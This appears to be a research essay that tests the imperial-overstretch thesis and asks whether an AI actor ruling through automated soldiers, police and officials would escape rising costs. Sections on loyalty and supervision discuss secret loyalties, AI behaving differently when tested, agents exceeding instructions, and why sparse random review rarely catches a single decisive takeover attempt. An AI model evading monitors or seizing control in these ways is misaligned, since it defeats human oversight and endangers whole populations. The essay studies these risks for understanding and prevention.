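Cause and effect are harder to separate. Qing China's spending rose by about 2 percent a year over long stretches of its late history, and Roman and colleagues treat this as a sign of the growing burden of empire. Yet they attribute the strain mainly to large internal rebellions, so the state was partly paying for a loss of control that had already begun. Decline can also raise the burden without any new spending. If a state with an income of 100 spends 5 on defence, and its income falls to 80 while that spending stays the same, its defence burden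 rises from 5 to 6.25 percent. Kennedy can fairly answer that causation may run both ways, but a correlation between heavy commitments and decline cannot establish that the commitments contributed to the decline.

The most damaging objection is that the thesis has no threshold for excessive military spending. If a state later declines, any level of spending can be called "too large", in Kennedy's phrase. A single number for all states would be unreasonable because states differ, but the formula used for Philip II's debts gives each state its own limit. A theory of overstretch needs a rule of that kind, fixed before anyone knows the outcome.

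### A version that could fail

A testable form of the thesis might look like this. The particular numbers are only illustrations, but some numbers are necessary.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Which states | Every great power since 1816, chosen by a fixed rule, whether or not it declined |
| When a state is overstretched | Its defence burden stays at least 3 percentage points above that of the median great power for ten years |
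| What should follow | Investment falls, and growth drops at least half a point below that of similarly rich countries |
| How soon | Within twenty years |
| What would count against it | Overstretched states do no worse than the rest, or do not recover after cutting their burdens |

By this rule the Soviet Union was overstretched, but Britain before 1914 was not, and neither is the United States today. Supporters who prefer a measure that includes debt or unfunded promises to allies could use one, as long as they chose it before looking at the results.

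Researchers could then ask whether overstretch raises the risk of losing rank, using a hazard model:

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta B_{i,t-10} + \gamma X_{i,t-10}}$$

where $h_0(t)$ is the ordinary risk at age $t$, $B$ is state $i$'s defence burden ten years earlier, and $X$ stands for other causes, such as how fast poorer rivals were catching up. The thesis predicts that $\beta$ is above zero. If $\beta$ were 0.1, an extra 5 points of burden would raise the yearly risk by about 65 percent. The ten-year delay helps to separate cause from effect, though a government that foresees decline may still arm in advance.

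There may be too few cases for a firm answer. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per explanatory variable, so the eighteen losses of rank in MacDonald and Parent's work on retrenchment would barely support two. Going further back would add cases, but for most of them historians would have to replace defence budgets with a cruder measure, such as soldiers per head.

Some scholars argue that overstretch occurs because domestic coalitions gain from expansion while others pay for it. If they are right, the burden should depend more on who governs than on the empire's age or size.

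## Which costs of rule an AI actor could automate

If the burden of empire depends on who governs, it might be much lighter for a ruler who needed very few people. Habsburg Spain and the British Empire ruled through soldiers and officials who expected pay and could refuse orders. An AI actor would have replaced most of these soldiers and officials.

The term "AI actor" covers two cases. One is an AI system that pursues its own goals and answers to no human. The other is a small group of people, perhaps a president and a few allies or the heads of a company, that rules mainly by giving orders to AI systems. Neither exists yet. China's government uses a lot of AI but still depends on millions of employees, so it isn't an AI actor, though its experience provides some of the best evidence. The main difference between the two kinds is that the human group must trust its AI systems, while the AI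 system must trust its own copies and successors.

### Soldiers and police

Replacing soldiers would save too little money to raise growth noticeably. Suppose a state spends 3 percent of GDP on its military and a third of this goes on pay and pensions. Replacing everyone would save at most 1 percent of GDP, before the cost of the machines. At the earlier estimate of 0.07 points of growth for each point of spending, this would raise growth by at most 0.07 points.

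Securing obedience is a more important cost. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which security forces tie a government to its people. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from, its forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints and make revolution, the population's last resort, much harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) raises a similar concern about would-be dictators, who have always needed many other people to cooperate.

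These arguments are hypothetical, since no state has yet automated its army or police. People still launch, repair and supply today's drones. Holding a hostile city also takes more than firepower, because someone has to settle disputes and keep the water running.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Among the costs of rule, the evidence is best for surveillance. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how local police agencies in China bought facial-recognition AI and what happened to unrest afterwards. They used 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

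Police purchases of the software rose substantially in the quarter after an episode of unrest, but only slightly just before one. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras, which suggests that they meant to use the software and not just show it off.

It was harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because the police bought most of it where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how much people protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in prefectures (large administrative districts) whose police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern local governments.

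The study also found that agencies with more facial-recognition AI hired fewer police afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is direct evidence that AI can replace some of the staff a state needs for control. But the police still needed people to use the information from the cameras.

Surveillance may have helped the economy in one respect. Firms were producing about 49 percent more software, including commercial products, two years after their first contract with the police in an area that had recently seen unrest. In Gilpin's terms, some spending on protection was also investment, as military research sometimes is.

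The records of unrest come from a database built from news reports. If prefectures with more police AI also censored local news more effectively, some of the missing protests may have happened but gone unreported. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six such systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. It finds features that enable authoritarian practices, such as the use of administrative data for policing and political punishment, under both democratic and autocratic governments. The study covers only systems with enough public documentation in English, so it can't show how common these features are. It also doesn't measure whether the systems reduced unrest.

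### What it would cost to watch everyone

East Germany is a useful benchmark. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16.4 million people, or one for every 180, and roughly 180,000 informants.

Suppose a state wants to follow everything its residents say and write, and each resident talks for two hours and writes 2,000 words a day. Suppose also that a full-time employee would cost $50,000 a year today. An officer who works 1,760 hours a year could listen to between two and three residents. For AI, assume that transcription costs 20 cents per hour of speech and a small language model costs 50 cents per million tokens (word fragments). These are plausible commercial prices for inexpensive systems, and a state with its own computers might pay less.

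| | What it covers | Yearly cost per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the Stasi's ratio | Selected people, letters and calls | $280 |
| Human listeners | All speech | $21,000 |
| AI | All speech and writing | $150 |

The AI system would cost about half as much as the Stasi's staff and cover far more. Human listeners would cost more than a hundred times as much as the AI system for the same coverage, and they would have to make up about two fifths of the population. Nearly all of the $150 pays for transcription, and about $5 pays for reading and assessing the text.

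The comparison leaves out the microphones in every home, data networks, storage and way around encryption that the state would need. Video would add far more data. The comparison also doesn't account for informants' ability to ask questions and win people's confidence, or for residents who learn to say nothing near a phone.

Mistakes could cancel much of the saving. If the system wrongly flags one resident in a thousand each day, it raises 16,400 false alarms a day, or about 6 million a year. If each takes an officer 20 hours to investigate, the state needs about 68,000 officers, three quarters of the Stasi's full-time staff. With one false alarm per 100,000 residents a day, it needs only about 680. A second AI system could check the alarms first, but it might make the same mistakes or lack the same information.

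A regime also needs more than surveillance to stay in power. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition in 1989, but the East German regime still fell within months, after the Soviet Union had made clear that it would not intervene and the authorities had held back from firing on the crowds in Leipzig. Better surveillance would not have overcome that reluctance, but automated forces might have, so combining surveillance with automated force is more dangerous than using either alone.

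### Officials

AI could reduce the cost of governing distant places more than any other cost of rule. In the earlier example, administrative cost outgrew revenue because distant land cost more to govern. An AI official costs roughly the same to run in a remote province as in the capital. If distance no longer raised costs, administrative cost would grow only as fast as revenue, and Elvin's argument about the bureaucracy would be much weaker.

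AI could also make an empire less dependent on local elites who might break away. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, "if successfully controlled", would not build independent power bases or take bribes. These officials could also apply new rules almost at once and more consistently than people do. A central government could then rule a province directly without appointing a governor who might rebel.

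An AI actor would still need accurate information. An AI tax inspector that receives false harvest reports will set the wrong tax, however well it reasons, and villagers have as much reason to lie to a machine as to a human official. Some of Tainter's other causes of rising administrative costs also don't depend on human staff. Old rules can stay in place when a government adds new ones, and it may write more of them if AI makes drafting easier.

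Keeping a person in the process also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Sania and colleagues found that safeguards relying on human oversight can fail because users don't follow them. Removing a reviewer who approves everything saves a salary and loses very little protection. A careful reviewer provides more protection but slows the system down, which gives governments a reason to drop the check.

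### Loyalty, and who supervises the AI

Rulers have had to win or compel loyalty, often by sharing power and income with the people who carried out their orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could let a small group seize power without the support of such people. They identified three main dangers: AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders instead of the law, secret loyalties in AI systems that are hard to detect, and a few people's exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

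Secret loyalties threaten the ruler as well as everyone else. A president at least knows who the generals are and who their friends are, but may not know there is anyone to suspect if engineers have built a hidden loyalty into an AI army. A human ruling group would therefore need to trust the few people who train and update its systems, and those people could demand a lot in return.

Identical copies also change the risk of mutiny. Suppose a ruler orders twenty units to suppress a protest, needs at least fifteen of them, and faces a 5 percent chance that any one unit will refuse. If the units decide independently, the operation fails about 3 times in 10,000. If all twenty run the same AI system, and so all obey or all refuse, it fails 1 time in 20. Real soldiers don't decide independently, because they watch one another and mutinies spread. Developers can also test an AI system far more often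 than a general can test an army, though a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Still, a ruler who replaces many people with copies of one system loses the protection of having some obey when others refuse.

AI agents need supervision for more ordinary reasons too, as developers found in 2026 when some of their own agents exceeded their instructions. The cost of supervision depends on what the ruler fears. Suppose that people review a random 1 percent of an agent's actions and recognise every bad one they see. If the agent breaks the rules 500 times, the chance of catching it at least once is

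$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

If an AI actor breaks the rules only once, in a decisive attempt to seize control, the chance of catching it is 1 percent. Light supervision can therefore control petty corruption but offers little protection against a coup.

Closer supervision requires either more people or more AI. With one person for every thousand agents, an administration of a million agents would still need a thousand human supervisors, any of whom could join a conspiracy. AI supervisors would be cheaper but might share the faults of the systems they check. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour, because of its speed, scale and complexity. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups*, the report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that someone who seizes power through AI must trust it and can't easily use people to control it as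 well. A human group that tries to escape its dependence on people could therefore end up handing power to the AI itself.

An AI system with its own goals would not need to buy human loyalty once machines did all its essential work. It would still need to know that a copy sent to run a distant region would keep the same goals, and that a more capable successor would inherit them. Nobody has shown how to guarantee either, and an AI system might find the problem nearly as hard as its developers do.

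### Succession and lock-in

A ruler's death has often started a struggle for power, but an AI system need not die. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years or longer. The institution could store its goals as digital data and keep many copies to correct errors.

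Suppose that each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and that any two sound copies can repair the third. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or about once in 3,400 years. More copies would make failure rarer still. But the calculation has the same weakness as the human army's reliability, since one faulty update could corrupt every copy at once. Perfectly preserved data can also become ambiguous when circumstances change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could keep the original AI system and consult it about what its goals meant.

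Automation only partly solves the problem of succession for the human group. The members still grow old, unless medicine changes that, and they may disagree about who will give the orders next. They could instruct their AI systems to carry out their wishes after they die, but then the AI systems would be ruling, and any mistake in the instructions would stay in force.

Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that abolishing slavery and securing women's suffrage required changes in existing power structures, through social movements, democratic politics or sometimes revolution. They worry that AI could make a regime resistant to all three. This would be a grave loss for the people living under it, but a regime that can suppress every internal challenge might still lose its position to a faster-growing rival. Such lock-in also makes it harder to abandon a policy that no longer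 works.

### The population's claim on income

States have needed their citizens to work and pay taxes as well as fight. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this dependence encouraged governments to provide schools and political rights. They compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

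This would ease the pressure on investment in Gilpin's account of decline. In the earlier example, consumption always took 72 percent of income, so rising protection costs had to come out of investment. Suppose instead that the population stays constant and the ruler keeps total consumption at its original level, while income grows by 2 percent a year and protection costs by 4 percent.

| Share of income | Start | After 36 years, consumption keeps its share | After 36 years, consumption stays at its original level |
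|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 72% | 72% | 35% |
| Protection | 8% | 16% | 16% |
| Investment | 20% | 12% | 49% |

Nobody becomes poorer in absolute terms, but investment rises to nearly half of income instead of falling to an eighth. The ruler could do this only if people accepted a shrinking share of income or could no longer resist.

The experience of oil states suggests that a population can keep a claim on income after its taxes have become unimportant. Gulf governments have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies for their citizens, presumably in part to keep the peace, and they also need soldiers and elites to stay loyal. A human group that had automated production but still relied on a human army would therefore have to keep sharing its income. An elected government would also have to keep winning elections.

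If most people lived on state payments, citizens could depend on the state instead of the state depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give the state economic leverage, since it could threaten to withdraw people's income. The payments would still be an expense, but they would also buy obedience. An AI system with automated force and no concern for people could stop paying altogether, with terrible consequences for those who relied on the payments.

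### Gilpin's internal changes

Gilpin thought five internal changes weaken a dominant state. Neither kind of AI actor would escape all five, and the two kinds would escape different ones.

| Internal change | AI system with its own goals | Small human group |
|---|---|---|
| Growth slows | Could still happen | Could still happen |
| Weapons become more expensive | Remains, without soldiers' pay | Remains, without soldiers' pay |
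| Consumption rises | Disappears, unless its goals require something similar | Disappears for the population only if the group can safely ignore it |
| The economy shifts to services | Much less of a problem | Much less of a problem |
| Affluence changes values | Disappears, though retraining could change its goals | Remains among the rulers |

Rising consumption is the most important of these costs for the overstretch argument. An AI system might still have goals that consume resources, such as building monuments or running vast simulations, and that spending would compete with investment much as household consumption does now.

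A human group that ruled through AI would keep more of the old weaknesses. Its members could become complacent or quarrel, and automation would leave fewer people able to object. A competent minister might limit the damage done by a king's lazy heir, but an obedient AI administration would carry out the heir's bad decisions quickly and everywhere.

For either kind of actor, AI that could do most office, teaching and care work might let productivity in services rise as fast as in manufacturing. Growth could still slow as easy discoveries ran out, and weapons would still become more expensive if rivals kept improving theirs.

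## Would an AI actor's costs still rise?

Automating soldiers and officials would make rule cheaper, but Gilpin's argument depends on how fast costs grow. In the earlier calculation, protection costs grew by 4 percent a year and income by 2, so protection's share of income doubled from 8 to 16 percent in about 36 years. In general, the time a share needs to rise from $s_0$ to $s^*$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln(s^*/s_0)}{\ln\left(\frac{1+g_P}{1+g_Y}\right)}$$

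where $g_P$ is the growth rate of protection costs and $g_Y$ that of income. If AI cut the starting share from 8 percent to 2, protection would need about 107 years to reach 16 percent. That is 71 years longer, but the share still gets there. It stops rising only if income grows at least as fast as protection costs.

Rivals largely determine how fast those costs grow. If they spend a fixed share of their income on arms and the leader always outspends them by a fixed ratio, as country A did in the first example, the leader's protection costs grow as fast as its rivals' economies.

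| Leader's growth | Rivals' growth | Years from 8% to 16% | Years from 2% to 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 36 | 107 |
| 20% | 22% | 42 | 126 |
| 20% | 40% | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 4% | 4% | Never | Never |
| 4% | 2% | Never (share halves every 36 years) | Never (share halves every 36 years) |

In the third row, AI makes every economy grow ten times as fast as in the first, and the same saving adds nine years instead of 71.

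Even the lower starting share may not last, because rivals can automate too. If machines let everyone field the same forces for a quarter of the money, rivals that keep spending as much as before will field four times the forces. To keep its lead, the AI actor would have to do the same, and its burden would return to 8 percent. Cheaper weapons therefore save money only if rivals lack them or buy fewer than they could afford, whereas the savings from cheaper surveillance and officials don't depend on what rivals do.

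### The cost of staying at the frontier

An AI actor would also have to stay ahead in AI itself, where the best systems get more expensive every year even though matching a fixed capability gets cheaper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the table uses a factor of 4.5.

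| | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing to match today's best model | 100 | 33 | 11 | 4 |
| Computing to train the newest model | 100 | 450 | 2,025 | 9,113 |

A follower content to be two years behind would need less than a hundredth of the leader's computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite other research which found that algorithms have improved faster at the frontier than at small scale, so small followers may gain less. The leader's spending also rises more slowly than its computing, because chips improve.

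The leader also pays for failed experiments. By one estimate, only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. The ratio appears to be similar at Chinese companies, so followers evidently still have to experiment a lot even when they copy what worked.

*The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that capital spending by the largest cloud-computing companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, or grown by about 55 percent a year. If such spending took 2 percent of a country's income and kept growing at that rate, while income grew by 6 percent a year including inflation, its share would reach 16 percent in under six years. Spending growth would presumably slow long before then. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the size of the economy among the possible limits.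 They also report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An AI actor could perhaps override such opposition, but it would still have to build the power stations.

Most of this spending is not protection in Gilpin's sense, because data centres earn money. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, roughly as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, so costs have not obviously grown faster than income. But investors have paid for much of the expansion, and cheap imitations could reduce the revenue. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computers can run the models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that recent open-weight models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion.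 According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices again in October 2026, with MiniMax claiming a 70 percent reduction in cost.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, to measure how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open-weight model took to reach a score that a proprietary model had already achieved.

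| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, October 2025 | 3 months (7 ECI points) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months (8 ECI points) | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model in cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
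| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

These lags are very short compared with the decades machinery took to spread in the nineteenth century, but the trend is less clear. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap had narrowed again, partly because the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. The same month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 points on a broad index, against 65 for the leading American model. A follower can match the leader on one task while trailing far behind overall. Public comparisons also leave out models that developers use internally before release, so the real lead is probably somewhat longer.

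Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese lag to grow to as much as nine months. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia. American developers have also made it harder to train one model on another's answers, a practice called distillation. A leader can therefore slow diffusion, but it loses sales and gives its rivals a reason to build their own supply chain. DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei's chips.

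### Sabotage by rivals

A rival that cannot keep up may attack instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state seeking a monopoly on advanced AI should expect other states to disable its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The other states would start by spying, then covertly tamper with training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and as a last resort use missiles.

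This threat seems especially serious for an AI actor. A state that has replaced its soldiers, police and officials with AI depends on its data centres for all their work, and one successful attack could stop all of it at once. Burying the data centres would help only a little. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground construction takes three to five times as long and could push a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and refitting the site for ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult. If the computing power used in training keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, a project needs ten times as much after about eighteen months, so the underground site would be too small before it opened.

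The theory assumes that rivals can see what the leader is doing and can stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats both as conditions for a stable standoff, but neither is certain to hold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if large projects became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. An actor far ahead in AI might well become that resistant. It would then spend less on cyber defence than the theory implies, but face a higher risk of war.

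Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) defeats its own purpose. Rivals can keep pace with the leader by stealing its research, and if they can't, they have reason to attack before the leader finishes. Strict secrecy may also put off the best researchers, and it concentrates the work in places that one attack could destroy. Racing also makes the developer more likely to lose control of its AI.

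They think that states would therefore prefer mutual restraint. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the other state holds back, then holding back is the better choice when

$$10p > 2p + (1-p)$$

or whenever $p$ is above one in nine. The result depends on the 2. If racing alone were worth 12, each state would race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman keep that number low because they expect even the winner to face war, a loss of control or the end of its own democracy. The last of these would not deter a small group that wanted to rule alone.

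### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

The case for falling costs starts from the same lag of a few months. If the leader's output or ability doubles every $D$ months and a follower always stays $L$ months behind, the follower's level as a share of the leader's is

$$\frac{Y_F}{Y_L} = 2^{-L/D}$$

| Leader doubles every | Follower 4 months behind | Follower 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 99% | 99% |
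| Year | 79% | 67% |
| 4 months | 50% | 30% |
| Month | 6% | 0.8% |

A lag behind the leader that hardly matters at today's rates of economic growth would be overwhelming if the leader doubled in size every month. Within each row of the table, though, the leader and the follower grow at the same rate, so the leader's burden falls only while growth is accelerating.

That is the situation Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines. Its author, Tom Davidson, argues that once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can turn output directly into more labour, which produces more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect a large acceleration. His illustration uses the equation

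$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is starting output and $k$ sets the pace. Suppose the leading bloc has 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world 40, and that $k$ is 0.0005, so that they start by growing at 3 and 2 percent a year.

| | Start | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading bloc's output | 60 | 150 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Rest of the world's output | 40 | 67 | 100 | 118 |
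| Leading bloc's share | 60% | 69% | 86% | 98% |

Here protection becomes almost free, because the rivals' economies become negligible relative to the leader's. The equation cannot hold for long, since it predicts infinite output shortly after year 33, but it only has to hold until the leader is far ahead of its rivals.

The result also requires the leader to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, and if all the other countries traded with one another, they would outgrow it. Davidson thinks an AI lead could raise the American share above half. He notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. That figure requires applying the eightfold rise to the ratio of American to foreign output, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. But Britain is an awkward precedent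 because it lost its lead after other countries copied its machinery.

Davidson thinks copying is the most serious objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by selling AI services abroad, and other countries would own the robots those factories built. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated government effort that made the leading country poorer at first. Democracies with competing companies are badly suited to that. A group that had seized power and ruled through obedient AI would find it much easier, and an AI system with its own goals presumably would too. Such a system would employ few people who could sell its secrets or take them to a competitor.

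A temporary lead might also become permanent if the leader claimed most of the resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would have far more resources than everyone else. But if countries claimed space resources in proportion to their economies, the leader would keep its share without increasing it.

Even one company might outgrow the rest of the world, though Davidson thinks this is unlikely. It would need to turn perhaps $1 trillion of machinery into more than the $400 trillion that everyone else owns before a competitor caught up with its AI. If its machinery doubled every month, this would take nine months. Davidson estimates that physical capital would at first double about once a year, and at that pace the company would need almost nine years.

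### How strong is the feedback in 2026?

Software progress could accelerate before factory production does. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. They conclude that research would speed up enormously once the two totals were similar. Whether AI progress then sustains itself depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

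Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three quantities:

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

Here $r$ is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, $e$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and $c$ is the gain in ECI points from more efficient algorithms. If the product is above 1, one extra point of capability eventually produces more than one further point, and progress accelerates even with the same number of researchers and chips.

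They set $r$ at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put $c$ at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The condition then holds if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. Anthropic staff later reported working four times as fast with Claude. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9 percent a point, well below the required 15 percent.

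Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, respondents reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. On the other hand, by one estimate, algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would roughly double $r$ if research effort grew no faster.

| Speed-up over 16 points | Gain per point | Product if efficiency triples yearly | Product if it grows tenfold yearly |
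|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Only one of the six combinations passes the threshold, and it uses the most generous figure for both uncertain quantities. The speedup in human work also overstates the speedup in research, because research needs computing for experiments too. The feedback is therefore probably too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration at present. But the margin is too small to be reassuring, because a 16-point average would hide any recent increase. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as "very loose" and says an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

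Other evidence suggests the feedback is strengthening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from pasting short snippets from chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day by late August. The chart does not measure what the researchers discovered with AI.

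The agents' independent discoveries look more modest. METR tested six models on speeding up the training of a small language model, a task on which people had already achieved a 33-fold improvement. The Decoder reports that the agents could spend up to $10,000 each but made only small contributions. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. If the comparison holds, an early burst of progress may fade.

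An acceleration might also be confined to part of the work. Suppose that two necessary steps each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing at all, overall efficiency would only double. Similarly, AI might become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at running factories or armies, where a lead over other states would matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

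A moderate feedback also speeds up followers, because a rival whose AI is four months behind has research assistants almost as good as the leader's. The lead widens only if the leader's advantage in AI speeds up its research by more than copying speeds up the follower's.

### Does an AI actor need allies?

An AI actor would have little use for allied soldiers, but it would still need goods from other countries. Making advanced chips depends on many specialised firms, including the Dutch company ASML, whose machines no American firm can replace quickly. In one of Davidson's scenarios, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output could survive that and still come out ahead. It could also threaten to end trade to get better terms, or cut its ties gradually.

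Allies also affect the size of the opposing side. Suppose the leader has 25 percent of world output, its allies 30 and its rivals 45. If the leader faces the rivals alone, their economies total 1.8 times its own. If its former allies join them, the total rises to 3 times, and matching their spending takes two thirds more of the leader's income, assuming opponents spend the same share of theirs in both cases. If the allies instead share the work in proportion to their income, the rivals' economies total only 0.8 times the bloc's, and the leader's burden is less than half what it would be alone, though free riding would reduce that saving.

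However, trade with allies spreads the leader's technology, and the allies have reason to fear that part of the bloc will later outgrow them. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold such a bloc together. A small group that had just seized power would struggle to offer either, and other governments might trust an AI system with its own goals even less. Such an actor may go without allies because it can't attract any, more than to save resources.

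### What to measure

The two cases make different predictions about quantities that people could track.

| Quantity | If costs keep rising | If costs fall | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the leader and its rivals | Rivals grow faster | The leader grows faster, and the gap widens | No AI-driven divergence yet |
| Followers' lag | Steady or shorter | Longer, or steady while progress accelerates | 3–7 months, direction disputed |
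| Research gained per ECI point | Stays below about 15% | Rises above it | About 9%, probably less |
| Cost of the frontier | Grows faster than the leader's income | Grows more slowly | Rising fast, largely on investors' money |
| Leading bloc's share of world output | Below half | Above half and rising | US about 25%; US and allies above 50% |
| Breadth of progress | Mostly software and mathematics | Factories, energy and weapons too | Few firms report gains |

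The third row matters most for early warning and is the hardest to fill in. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for how much developers spend on running AI for their own research, and they ask companies to release them. An AI actor would have good reason to keep such figures secret, so outsiders might have to rely on chip purchases, electricity use and the lag of published models. Those signs could come late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback with a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for infections, and finds that a system can pass the threshold for self-amplification before any acceleration is visible.
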